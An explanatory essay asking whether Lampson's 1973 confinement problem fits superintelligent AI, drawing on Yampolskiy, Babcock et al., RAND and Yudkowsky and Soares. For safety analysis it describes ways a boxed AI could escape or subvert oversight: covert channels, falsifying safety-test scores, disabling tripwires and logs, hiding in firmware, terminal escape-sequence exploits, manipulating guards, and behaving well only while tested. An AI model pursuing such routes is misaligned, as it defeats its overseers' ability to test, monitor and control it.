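# Does Lampson's confinement problem fit a superintelligent AI?

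## Lampson's confinement problem and its use for AI

In computer security, the confinement problem is how to run a program so that it can pass information only to its caller. Butler Lampson, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, named the problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) and proposed a handful of rules for solving it. He wrote the three-page paper in the era of time-sharing, when many people used one large machine at once and ran each other's programs on it.

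Writers on the risks of advanced AI later adopted the word "confinement" and much of Lampson's other vocabulary. They apply it to a superintelligent AI, meaning one that outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. AI confinement means preventing such a system from having any unauthorised exchange with, or effect on, the world outside its computer. If this is the same problem as Lampson's, AI developers can use fifty years of results about leaks and how to stop them, but if it is a different problem, some of those results will fail when developers rely on them. Whether the two problems are the same depends heavily on what Lampson assumed.

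### The parties

A freelance translator in 1973 might rent time on a shared computer and work out her income tax with a program that a software firm keeps on the same machine. The program needs her earnings, debts and donations, but she would rather the firm did not see them.

The translator is the caller (Lampson's word is "customer"). The tax program is the confined program, which Lampson calls the "service". The firm is the owner. It supplied the program and may have written anything into the code. The supervisor is the trusted core of the operating system, which shares out processor time, memory and files among everyone on the machine. Its access controls already stop the tax program from opening the translator's other files. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from leaking the figures she has to give it, which those controls don't protect.

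### Seven ways to leak

Lampson lists seven leaks, numbered from 0 to 6, and sorts them into three types of channel.

Five of the seven leaks use storage, meaning state that the confined program can write and some unconfined program can read, at once or later. In the crudest, the tax program keeps its variables from one run to the next, so it can hold the translator's figures until the firm calls it and then return them. It can also write them to a permanent file in the firm's directory. A temporary file works nearly as well, provided the firm checks often enough to read it before the program finishes and the file disappears. Banning temporary files would cripple programs, which need them for legitimate work. The program can also send a message to one of the firm's own processes through the system's messaging facility. The last storage leak uses file locks, and it looks so little like storage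 that it needs a separate explanation.

A legitimate channel is an output the program is supposed to have. The tax program charges for its work and the firm must get a copy of the bill, so the program can hide data in the amount. A charge of 20.37 instead of 20.36 might mean that the client has foreign income. Lampson says that restricting the form of bills can cut this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes more drastic measures. If the firm also pays for the computer time its program uses, the amount of time can carry hidden data too, and the remedy is to make the caller pay for it.

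Lampson's covert channels are paths that nobody meant to carry information. The tax program can alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, or vary how often it forces the machine to fetch blocks of memory from disk. This slightly changes the speed of everyone else's programs, and a process that the firm runs at the same time can measure the changes and decode the message. The channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that codes from information theory can get the message through reliably however small the program's effect on the system is, provided it is not zero.

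Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that security researchers later came to call storage channels "covert" as well, and to classify legitimate channels under "information hiding". A modern claim to close covert channels may therefore refer to what Lampson called storage channels.

### One bit through a file lock

Many operating systems prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it, since the reader might otherwise get a half-changed record. The supervisor enforces this with a lock on each open file. A lock has two states, and any program with access to the file can discover the state by trying to open the file.

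Suppose the tax program can read three files that the firm can write to, perhaps tables of tax rates. Lampson names them data, sendclock and receiveclock. An open file stands for "true" and a closed one for "false", whatever the file contains. A program sets a file to true by opening it and keeping it open, and to false by closing it. The program on the other side tests a file by trying to open it. If the attempt is refused, the file is true. If it succeeds, the file is false, and the program closes it again at once. Because a test briefly occupies the file, a program setting a file to true keeps trying until it succeeds.

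Now let the tax program send a single bit, a 1, to report that the translator has foreign income:

1. The tax program opens data. (For a 0 it would leave data closed.) Then it opens sendclock, as a signal that the bit is ready.
2. The firm's program has been testing sendclock over and over, and now meets a refusal. It tests data, meets a refusal there too, and records a 1. It opens receiveclock as a receipt.
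3. The tax program, which has been testing receiveclock, meets a refusal in its turn and closes sendclock.
4. The firm's program finds sendclock free and closes receiveclock.
5. The tax program finds receiveclock free. Both sides are ready for the next bit.

The two clock files are needed because neither program controls when the machine runs it. Without them, the receiver might read one bit twice or miss the next. Twenty rounds are enough to send any whole number up to about a million, which covers most incomes. The tax program does all this only by opening and closing files it has permission to read, without writing anything.

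Lampson credits this example, and the one about system load, to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. He classes it as a storage channel because the supervisor stores the lock's state, which one side can set and the other can read. The classification is not obvious, and Hook (2007) poses it as a question to students in *Confinement*, lecture slides for a computer security course. The leak is simple to fix once someone has noticed it. When another program tries to write to a file that a confined program is reading, the supervisor copies the file, lets the confined program continue with the copy, and gives the writer no sign that anyone was reading.

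### The rules

Lampson first requires that a confined program preserve no information within itself from one call to the next. He thought this was easy to enforce, since in a language such as ALGOL a procedure without persistent or global variables has nowhere to store information between calls.

One rule, total isolation, is enough to confine a memoryless program. It forbids the program to call any other program, where a call is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. Lampson rejects the rule because hardly any useful program could run under it. The rule would have to forbid requests to the supervisor, since the file-lock example shows that even an innocent-looking one can leak information. It would also have to forbid events that the program causes without requesting anything, such as the fetching of memory from disk.

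His next rule, transitivity, requires that anything a confined program calls be either confined or trusted. The rule relies on confinement being a condition imposed on a program while it runs, not a fixed property of it. The tax program may therefore call a sorting routine as long as the routine is confined too. The supervisor can't be confined because it has to deal with everybody, so the caller has to trust it not to leak her data or help a confined program leak it.

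This makes confinement depend almost entirely on the supervisor. Whoever writes it must list every channel through which data could get out and block each one. Lampson says the number is "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He also doubts that anyone will find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he treats his own examples as a sufficient list only to make a plausibility argument. The note does not prove that a real machine can confine a program.

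For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson adds the rule of masking, which requires that the caller be able to determine everything the confined program puts into them. The client therefore determines even its own bill. Lampson says this seemingly absurd arrangement is already used in industrial purchasing, where the seller publishes its rates, the client computes the charge from them and sends it with the order, and the seller can refuse the job. A trusted intermediary could compute the charge instead.

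Masking assumes that someone other than the program can work out the correct output. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, describes a case where nobody can. If the billing routine is inside an old proprietary program and the client can judge only whether a charge looks roughly plausible, she can no longer mask the channel. She can only put an upper limit on the leak, which is the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of messages sent through it.

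Covert channels also need an enforcement rule. The client may specify what load the tax program is to place on the machine, but the program can't be trusted to comply, so the supervisor has to make it match the specification by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. Lampson calls this "conceptually straightforward" but concedes that the cost may be high. If the caller can tolerate some leakage, he suggests the cheaper alternative of limiting the covert channel's capacity. Millen describes one of the simplest ways to do this, a setting that adds a fixed delay to every request a program makes of the system. Increasing the delay can slow the leak as much as needed, but it also slows all legitimate work.

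### What closing the channels costs

Two years after Lampson's note, Steven Lipner of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the United States government, examined what confinement would require in practice. His paper, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, replaces the customer and the service with a borrower and a "borrowed program", which must not pass the borrower's information to its author. To prevent leaks through storage, Lipner proposes stating a security policy formally and proving that the operating system never lets a borrowed program write to storage in violation of it. He links covert channels to the ability of the program and its author to perceive time. In the tax example, the firm detects the system load by noticing that its own process runs slower than usual, which it could not do if the process had no way to tell the time.

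In the passage that Hook's slides reproduce, he finds that one can close storage and legitimate channels with minimal loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seems to bring "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Multics, a time-sharing system of the period with strict security levels, shows where the penalty comes from. According to an account on the history site Multicians, a program working for a user with a high clearance could signal to a user with a lower one through its demand for processor time. To close that channel, the scheduler would have had to reserve fixed slots for the higher levels and leave the processor idle when they did not need them, even though time-sharing was meant to give that idle time to other users. A second channel used the way memory was fetched from disk, and for short messages it was about as fast as electronic mail. Closing it would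 have required extra bookkeeping and extra disk reads.

Storage channels are easy to close, as Lipner found, but only once somebody has identified them, which can be the hard part. Millen recalls a meeting at MITRE about an experimental secure operating system. He had just proved mathematically that its kernel obeyed the Bell-LaPadula model, a formal set of rules about who may read and write at each level of secrecy. The kernel's designer then explained how a highly classified process could signal to a lower one by using up the disk quota, which the lower process could detect. The proof was correct, but the model had left out the quota, which was a piece of shared state. Lampson had expected this kind of problem, and wrote that the main difficulty with storage was identifying all the kinds that a supervisor provides.

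It is harder to establish whether anyone used such channels outside a laboratory. Millen reports that the question went unanswered for years because the subject was sensitive, until Bob Morris simply answered "Yes" at a workshop. That is weak evidence, but Lampson's argument does not depend on how often such attacks happen.

### What the note takes for granted

Comparisons with AI often pass over four features of Lampson's text.

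Lampson wants to confine "an arbitrary program". He does not assume that the program is clumsy or its author lazy, and his rules do not depend on the program being unsophisticated. He promises only that a confined program cannot leak data. A program that works when free may stop working under confinement, and one that tries to escape may be trapped. His rules are therefore meant to cover clever programs as well as simple ones. If they fail for a clever program, the fault must lie in the list of channels or in the supervisor.

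Next, Lampson treats the safe running of untrusted programs as a largely solved problem. He writes in his opening paragraph that designers of protection systems know well enough how to build a controlled environment in which a possibly untrustworthy program can run safely. None of his seven leaks involves breaking through the access controls. Each gets data out of a machine whose ordinary protections are working as intended. Lampson therefore gives no advice on keeping a program from seizing the machine.

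A service can harm its customer by leaking her data or by failing to perform as advertised. Lampson sets the second kind of harm aside. He sees no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program, which means checking the code itself. This does not worry him much, because the dissatisfied customer keeps the evidence. If the tax program gets the sum wrong, the translator can use the incorrect return to claim compensation. Confinement is meant to prevent leaks, which generally leave the victim no sign.

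Finally, the confined program may tell its caller anything. The definition forbids transmission to any program "except its caller", and no rule restricts what the program returns to her. She called it to get results, and because the data were already hers, sending them back to her is not a leak. The tax program could print a false return, or advise her to wire money to the firm, without breaking confinement. Lampson would count that as failing to perform as advertised.

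### From time-sharing to AI

Lampson's problem entered AI writing through the question of whether people could confine a machine smarter than they are. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, argued that in the long run such confinement was "intrinsically impractical". The philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" simulated world, from which no information reaches ours, and judged it "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the link to Lampson explicit in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011, printed in a 2012 issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*), which recast Chalmers's leakproofing as the "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for it. Yampolskiy also adopted Lampson's term "covert channels" but changed its meaning.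 *The AI containment problem*, his later essay for general readers, defines them as channels "not intended for information transfer at all", which is Lampson's phrase word for word, and gives the example of an AI signalling in Morse code through its processor's cooling fan. But the essay adds that the designers of the confinement system do not anticipate these channels. Lampson's masking rule requires them to, because nobody can specify a program's input to a channel nobody has thought of.

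Work on AI containment changed Lampson's assumptions more than his terms. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) treat "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms for a practice whose purpose is to provide a safe place to test an AI that may have bad goals. They argue that such an AI might falsify the tests, disable the monitoring, plant dormant copies of itself in the firmware of nearby devices or break into computers on the internet. Disconnecting it from the network is not enough for their purposes, because it could still tamper with the tests and the hardware. They also do not assume that a controlled environment exists, noting that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they examined had had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. Their earlier paper, *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), starts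 from uncertainty about what properties, capabilities and motivations such systems will have.

The caller's position also changes. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* considers a confined AI that can only answer questions, which is about the closest AI equivalent of the tax program. Its answers, the one output that Lampson left open, still expose its operators to traps, social engineering and dependence on the AI.

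| | Lampson's program, 1973 | A confined superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | An arbitrary program, which its owner may have written in order to leak | A system whose abilities and motives are uncertain, possibly cleverer than its keepers; it need have no outside owner |
| **Host** | A shared machine with working access controls and a supervisor that the caller trusts | Virtual machines and sandboxes in which, as Babcock and colleagues found, critical flaws keep turning up |
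| **Receiver** | The owner, who collects stored data later or runs a process on the same machine | The operator who reads the output, other staff nearby, or any computer the AI can reach |
| **Harm** | The owner learns the caller's confidential data | Manipulated operators, falsified tests, copies on other machines and whatever the AI then does with them |
| **Memory** | None from one call to the next, which Lampson thought easy to enforce | Testers must also guard against persistence in hardware and firmware |
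| **Evidence of failure** | A leak generally leaves none; a wrong result stays in the caller's hands | The AI may hide its conduct until it is out of reach, and there may be no second attempt |

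## Three views on whether the 1973 problem fits AI

Writers mostly agree that a superintelligent AI differs from Lampson's tax program, but they disagree about how the differences affect the problem. Some think it is the same problem with a stronger attacker, so engineers can keep Lampson's rules and apply them more carefully. Others think that no amount of confinement can make such an AI both safe and useful. A third group would keep the tools of computer security but replace the threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what it can do and what the defender has to protect. Yampolskiy belongs to two of these groups, because he adapted Lampson's definition for AI and later helped write guidelines that go well beyond it.

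### The same problem with a stronger attacker

Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* begins by defining the task as keeping an artificially intelligent entity in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, unless a confinement authority has approved the exchange. Most of this definition comes from Lampson. He named both kinds of channel, and the confinement authority takes over the role his caller had of deciding what the program may send.

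Yampolskiy made two changes to Lampson's rule, one of which was to restrict information going in as well as information coming out. Under Lampson's rule, the tax program must not transmit the translator's figures to the firm, but the firm may send the program any information. Lampson's remedy for the file-lock leak even lets the program keep reading a file that the firm can write to. Yampolskiy forbids any unauthorised exchange, so an AI that gets hold of a manual for its own hardware has broken his rule without sending anything.

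Yampolskiy also changes who receives the leak. Every leak on Lampson's list goes to the owner, who supplied the program and can arrange a code in advance. Yampolskiy replaces the owner with the whole outside world, including computers and people who have made no arrangement with the AI and may not know they are receiving anything.

Lampson lets a confined program tell its caller anything, and Yampolskiy's definition likewise permits any exchange that the authority has approved. If the operators approve written answers and the AI writes one that ruins the operators, it has not escaped under this definition.

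*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which credits both Lampson and Yampolskiy, closes this gap with a mathematical definition. It treats a machine M as something that computes a function φ from one string of symbols to another. M is contained if neither the way it computes φ nor any answer φ(σ) it gives encodes or entails a leak of classified information. The first condition covers effects such as system load, and the second covers the answer itself, which Lampson did not restrict. The word "entails" makes both conditions strict, because a reader can sometimes work out a secret from an answer that doesn't contain it.

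The case for treating the two problems as one rests on four premises:

1. Lampson's rules apply to an arbitrary program, and an AI is a program.
2. A confined AI can affect the outside world only through its computer's outputs and physical effects, and through the people who see them.
3. Engineers can list those channels, then block each one or limit how much it carries.
4. Greater intelligence does not let a program exceed the limits of mathematics and physics.

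If all four premises hold, a superintelligence raises the standard engineers have to meet but doesn't change their task. The third premise is the weakest, because Lampson didn't expect anyone to find a rigorous way to identify every channel.

Some writers apply Lampson's rules to AI almost unchanged. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, presents masking and enforcement as rules for confining advanced AI, then lists ways an AI might still escape. It might manipulate hardware to create a covert channel despite physical isolation, which is the kind of leak Lampson's rules address. It might also offer a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in return for freedom. Masking would stop such an offer only if the operators could dictate the AI's answers, which would leave them little reason to use it.

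Schroeder de Witt's version fits more closely because it changes less. He keeps the customer, the service owner and the harm that Lampson worried about, but replaces the specified program with agents that learn and act strategically. If the translator gives her papers to an AI agent that the tax firm has trained, she still wants to hide her income from the firm and still has to worry about what the agent can encode in the bill. Lampson's question applies here with little change, because the danger is still that her secret will leak.

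Accepting his framing does not require optimism. Yampolskiy says his own protocol "might delay" the harm from superintelligence, and in a later essay he calls secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers more time. Yampolskiy (2020) gives his reasons in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. He separates methods that limit what an AI can do, such as sealed environments, off switches and tripwires, from methods that shape its goals, and reports general agreement that the limits are temporary measures at best. As cryptographers do, he studies the worst case, which for him is a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and he expects people to get only one chance to control it. Another version of the paper, *On Controllability of AI*, adds a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.

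Studying the worst case makes sense for a rule meant to hold for any program. Yampolskiy accepts that it is less informative about weaker systems. He points out that people can already verify and fully control a program that only plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves systems between these two extremes for later work.

### RAND's case for limits

Vermeer and Heitzenrater are more hopeful in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a report for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Their central hypothesis is that engineers can build safeguards on the limits of computation, information theory and physics, because a superintelligence would still have to obey them. In their scheme, these limits supply basic building blocks called primitives. Protocols combine the primitives, practices keep the protocols usable in real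 organisations, and a threat model defines exactly what the attacker can do.

They illustrate the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, and an AI called AIvan that tries to intercept a message between them. AIvan becomes more capable as the scenario progresses, from discovering stored keys to inventing new physics. The defenders add a layer of protection at each stage. They move the keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leakage, and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a truly random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

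The one-time pad is an example of a limit on intelligence. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and Alice and Bob share one random key bit. Alice adds the key to the message, counting 1 + 1 as 0, and sends the result. If AIvan intercepts a 1, Alice may have meant yes with a key of 0 or no with a key of 1. Both keys were equally likely, so the intercepted bit doesn't change the probability of either message. For a message m and an intercepted text c, P(m | c) = P(m). A more intelligent AIvan would do no better, because the intercepted text alone contains no information about the message.

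AIvan could bypass the mathematics by persuading someone to hand over the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and suggest requiring several people to approve an action or to combine their shares of a secret. If an AI has a one-in-ten chance of persuading each of three guards, and those chances are independent, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading all three. But an argument that works on one guard may well work on the next, so the combined chance could be close to one in ten.

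They acknowledge that perfect containment may never exist. Good safeguards would make an attack take more time, computing power or energy, and would give people a better chance of noticing it and responding.

The AIvan example supports the fourth premise more than confinement. AIvan is an eavesdropper trying to learn other people's secrets, whereas Lampson's untrusted program already has the secret and is trying to send it out. The pad can even help a leaker. If the tax firm builds one into its program, the program can scramble the translator's income before hiding it in the bill, and the hidden bits will look random to her. The RAND approach does apply to particular gates in the container. An AI that lacks a secret key can't forge the operator's digital signature through intelligence alone, provided the signature scheme is sound and nobody gives the key away.

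Two critiques of arguments from complexity weaken RAND's point about computation, though neither responds to RAND directly. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that complexity theory mostly describes the limiting behaviour of fully general, deterministic solutions. If a problem is NP-hard, on the usual assumptions no such method solves every instance efficiently, but an attacker may need to solve only one instance and may accept an approximate or lucky answer. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that arguments from complexity overlook extra resources, constant factors and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. These objections count against a general claim that hard problems will hold a superintelligence back, but they do not apply to the one-time pad, whose security does not depend on how hard any problem is.

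Real systems also tend to fail well short of the limits. The Stuxnet worm reached the control systems of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which had no direct internet connection, and its creators needed no new physics to do it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater can answer that they want to make attacks harder and expose attempts, as security engineers have always done. But that answer depends on defenders being able to recover after an attack, and Babcock and colleagues think recovery might not be possible after an AI escapes.

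### A different problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the premise of the comparison. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they concede that developers could easily seal an AI in by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and letting nobody near them. The AI would then be harmless but useless, because it could not cure cancer or invent anything for anyone.

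Developers want superintelligence for such results, so they eventually have to open a channel. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine developers letting the AI talk to only one person, Alice (not RAND's Alice). She asks for a new technology, and the AI explains how to build it. She orders the parts, assembles them and follows the steps, many of which she does not understand because no human could have devised them. The AI can then act in the physical world through Alice.

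The Alice argument works even if nobody can manipulate her. She may keep every rule and never consider releasing the AI, as long as she carries out the instructions that her employers put her there to collect. Readers often mistake this for a claim about persuasion, in which the AI talks a suspicious guard into releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably do that too, and Yudkowsky once won a role-played version of the contest.

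The argument depends on these premises:

1. Developers build a superintelligence to get results that people could not produce themselves.
2. Somebody has to act on its output for the results to be worth anything.
3. People cannot check output of that kind well enough to be sure that it does only what the AI claims.
4. The AI does not share their aims.

The fourth can be false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that people might in principle build an AI that wants good outcomes, and such an AI would not need a box. They argue against the plan of keeping an AI with bad aims locked up while collecting its inventions.

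If they are right, Lampson's rules fail here even when engineers apply them perfectly. In the Alice argument, the whole danger lies in what the program returns to its caller, which those rules do not restrict. Masking would remove the danger only if Alice determined the output herself, and she cannot do that for the design of a machine that no human could have invented. The amounts of information also differ greatly. Lampson thought that restricting the form of a bill could cut its hidden message to a few bits or tens of bits. The design Alice asks for, at a hundred pages, 2,000 characters a page and 8 bits a character, would contain 1.6 million bits.

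*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* makes a similar point from theory, in discussing Chalmers's remark about complete imprisonment in a virtual world. Imprisoning an AI completely means treating all information about the real world as classified, and a machine sealed off to that degree cannot help with any real problem. Nobody therefore has a reason to build a perfectly contained machine, although it is the easiest kind to define. The argument does not show that every partly sealed machine is dangerous.

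The third premise is the weakest, because people can check some answers they could not have found. Suppose Alice asks for the two prime factors of a very large number, with the smaller one first. She multiplies them to check the product, and a standard test confirms that each is prime. Only one answer is correct, so the AI can choose whether to give it but cannot hide a message or a plan of its own in it. The question in effect masks the channel, even though Alice did not know the answer in advance. A cure for cancer is different because many molecules might work, and years of trials might not reveal everything the chosen one does. The argument is therefore strong for inventions and weak for questions with a single checkable answer, and it remains open how much of what developers want from a superintelligence falls into each group.

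*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues instead that an AI that only answers questions, though still dangerous, is strictly safer than one that can act freely, and that its keepers can add further precautions. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the comparison and still deny that the safer AI is safe enough. A box that lowers the risk may be worth having even if nobody should rely on it alone, and calling it useless both as a precaution and as a sole safeguard ignores that difference.

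They also consider the debate about boxes out of date. AI companies train their systems on computers connected to the internet, let them run code, and give them access to people's email and calendars because that makes money. A company that kept its AI tightly confined would fall behind a more reckless one. These commercial pressures matter a good deal to anyone who hopes to rely on confinement, but they don't affect whether Lampson's problem is the right model for an AI that somebody does confine.

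### Old tools and a new threat model

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy consider containment for a more limited purpose, testing an AI safely before anyone uses it. They agree with the pessimists that containment is no long-term solution, but see it as a way to develop AIs with better safeguards of their own. One such safeguard is value learning, in which an AI learns what people value and furthers it. Another is corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers correct its faults, or at least does not resist them. An AI with both properties would not need a container, but Babcock and colleagues expect developers to get these safeguards wrong the first time.

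Babcock and colleagues say that an AI may discover security flaws that no human has found. But the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* note that "vulns [vulnerabilities] aren't magic". Engineers know the main types of flaw and what an attacker can do with each, so they can limit the damage before anyone finds the particular bug. The AI's motives are also uncertain. Babcock and colleagues work from the theory that an AI with almost any goal will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gain resources. Even if the theory is false, they add, it can serve as a rough upper bound on the difficulty. They conclude that security techniques can help, but "only with reanalysis in light of this new threat model".

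Malware analysts already run potentially hostile programs to learn what they do. They usually run the sample in a virtual machine or an emulator, record its behaviour and wipe the machine afterwards. They use instruction-level emulation heavily, although it slows the program down a great deal, and Babcock and colleagues list it among the techniques for an AI container.

An analyst who has understood a sample can throw it away, but AI developers hope to keep the AI. They need scores they can trust, and they have to correct faults and test again. They also expect to run the AI across many linked machines with graphics processors. The driver software for these processors is very complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware, which gives an attacker many potential weaknesses to exploit. Babcock and colleagues found many sandboxing tools but none designed for this combination of requirements.

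The slides define an AI container by seven properties it must maintain. Because the container is meant for testing, this definition requires considerably more than Lampson's note does.

| What the container must ensure | An example of failure | Nearest thing in Lampson's note |
|---|---|---|
| Only intended code runs, and only in intended places | The AI's output exploits a bug in the program that displays it | He assumes that the host already ensures this |
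| No unexpected input or output channels | Memory activity produces radio signals that a modified phone can receive | His rules for storage and covert channels, which cover output only |
| Accurate logs and debugging information | The AI alters the record of what it did | None |
| Reliable tripwires, which stop the AI when something looks wrong | The AI disables the alarm | None |
| Reproducible execution | A suspicious event never recurs, because nobody recorded the inputs or random seeds | None |
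| Secure reset | Code survives in a device's firmware after the developers wipe the machine | A program must keep no memory between calls, which does not cover hardware |
| Isolation between tests | One experiment affects the next | The same rule about memory, in part |

Lampson's customer could manage without a reliable log because an error in a tax return could be found by checking the return against the tax rules. A developer who tests an AI for dangerous behaviour has no comparable output to check. The evidence is the log and the test score, which the AI may have a reason to change.

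Resetting a machine securely is also harder than following Lampson's rule about memory. The slides cite malware that hides below the level of programs. BadUSB rewrites the firmware of a USB device, which then reinfects the computer after someone removes the malware. IRATEMONK reprograms a hard disk's controller so that it occasionally adds code to programs as the computer reads them. A developer who deletes the AI and reinstalls everything may start the next experiment on a machine that the AI has altered.

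Even a printed answer can break the first requirement. Terminal windows, where programmers read a program's text output, treat certain sequences of characters as instructions, for example to change the colour. The slides describe a flaw in a terminal program called xterm. An attacker's text could set the window's title to a command and then make xterm type out the title as if the user had entered it. An operator could run an AI's command just by viewing its answer on such a terminal.

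These requirements explain why disconnecting the computer is not enough. Suppose an AI runs in a laboratory with no network connection and gains control of the machine that scores its safety tests. It gives itself excellent marks. No data have left the building and no unauthorised person has learned anything, so the AI has broken none of Lampson's rules. The developers then read the marks and connect the AI to the internet themselves. Such a disconnection, called an air gap, would have stopped a firm outside from learning the translator's income, but it doesn't stop an AI from tampering with a test inside the room. The slides also predict that developers will work on networked machines anyway to get anything done, and suggest routers that restrict where messages to and from the AI can travel.

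Like Lipner in 1975, Babcock and colleagues take cost into account. They distinguish three grades of containment. Light containment includes virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes, which researchers will use if they are convenient. Medium containment raises a project's cost but keeps it within the same order of magnitude. Examples are specialised hardware and measures that stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. Heavy containment is for cases that require strong theoretical assurance. It might limit the AI to a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order, or run it in encrypted form so that its intermediate steps are unintelligible without a key kept elsewhere. They think competition would probably rule out heavy containment, because any team that used it would fall behind.

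That leaves a gap at the top of the scale. Babcock and colleagues see no reason to think that any of the sandboxing products they examined could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, now or ever. They propose using different kinds of layers, so that a flaw in one does not open them all, and alarms that detect an attack on the inner layers before it reaches the outer ones. This is sound engineering against an attacker who makes mistakes, but they cannot say whether it works against one that makes very few. *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) calls containment a fundamentally cybersecurity concern that no viable branch of cybersecurity is equipped to address. That seems too strong, given how many of the seven requirements malware analysts already recognise.

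Restricting the purpose to testing gives Babcock and colleagues an answer to the Alice argument. A tester needs only evidence about the AI, not a cure for cancer, so a tightly sealed system can still be useful. But testers use that evidence to decide whether to release the AI, and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is a single bit. If the AI can influence that bit, eliminating the rest of its output will not help. It may not even need to tamper with anything, because if it recognises the test and behaves well until the test is over, the log will accurately record good behaviour.

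### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. **Does the attacker's intelligence matter?** Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on limits that bind any mind, however clever. Babcock and colleagues agree that flaws come in known types but expect a superintelligence to defeat every existing sandbox.
2. **How well do the defenders know the host?** Lampson's approach needs a complete list of channels out of the machine. Yampolskiy's version also requires control over what the AI learns about the machine it runs on.
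3. **Who receives what the program sends?** Lampson's receiver is a dishonest owner who knows what to look for. Alice is an honest employee doing her job, and she is the one person whom confinement does not keep the output from.
4. **What counts as harm?** If the danger is a lost secret, Lampson's rules apply almost as he wrote them. If it is a falsified test or a machine that Alice should never have built, the AI can do the damage without leaking anything.
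5. **Which boundaries fail in practice?** Frequent failures through ordinary software bugs would favour better engineering of the kind that Babcock and colleagues propose. If the failures come mainly from people opening channels because they want the results, Yudkowsky and Soares have the better account of the problem.

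## Does the attacker's intelligence matter?

Lampson's rules set no limit on how clever the confined program may be. Once the supervisor has closed the file-lock leak, even a superintelligent tax program can't send anything through the lock.

Lampson chose his examples of channels to cover the possibilities "which I have been able to think of", and a cleverer program may find a channel that nobody listed.

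Cleverness also helps a little when a channel is partly open. Suppose the supervisor limits the system-load channel to one bit a minute and the tax program runs for an hour. No encoding can reliably send more than 60 bits. A clumsy program might lose most of them to noise, while a clever one would use nearly all of them and choose the bits the firm most wants. Either program might still leak the translator's income, which takes only 20 bits.

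How much the attacker's intelligence matters depends on what a security guarantee rests on. Some guarantees are universal, meaning they hold for every program as long as the machine matches its designers' description. Others are computational, meaning that breaking them would take an impossible amount of computing power. The rest are provisional and last until somebody finds a flaw.

| Guarantee | Example | What it rests on | What a cleverer attacker gains |
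|---|---|---|---|
| **Universal** | A proof that an operating-system kernel does not leak | The real machine matches the mathematical model | Nothing within the model, but it may find where the machine differs |
| **Computational** | Running an AI in encrypted form | A mathematical problem is as hard as cryptographers believe | Nothing if the problem is hard, possibly everything if it is not |
| **Provisional** | An ordinary sandbox or virtual machine | Nobody has yet found a usable flaw | It finds the flaw sooner |

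### Guarantees that hold for every program

The standard way to state a universal guarantee is noninterference, from Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first does affects what the second can see. Goguen and Meseguer count confinement among the policies noninterference can express. In the tax example, the program must not interfere with the firm.

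They treat a computer as a machine that is always in some state. Users give it commands, which change the state, and the state determines what each user sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let see(firm, w) be what the firm sees after the machine has carried out w. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the tax program's commands. In this simplified notation, the tax program does not interfere with the firm if

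see(firm, w) = see(firm, purge(w)) for every sequence w.

In other words, the firm always sees what it would have seen if the tax program had done nothing.

A toy machine with two users shows how to prove this. The machine stores two numbers, p and f, which both start at 0. The tax program can set p to anything from 0 to 10. The firm can add 1 to f and sees only f. Suppose the firm adds 1, the program sets p to 7, and the firm adds 1 again. The firm sees 2, as it would have without the program's command.

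Checking one sequence at a time would never finish, because there are infinitely many. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, sets out a version of Goguen and Meseguer's method for covering them all by examining single steps. Call two states alike if the firm cannot tell them apart, which here means that f is the same in both. The machine is secure if it meets three conditions:

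1. Alike states show the firm the same output.
2. Any command, given in two alike states, leads to two states that are again alike.
3. A command from the tax program leads to a state that is alike to the one before it.

The toy machine meets all three, so no sequence of any length can leak.

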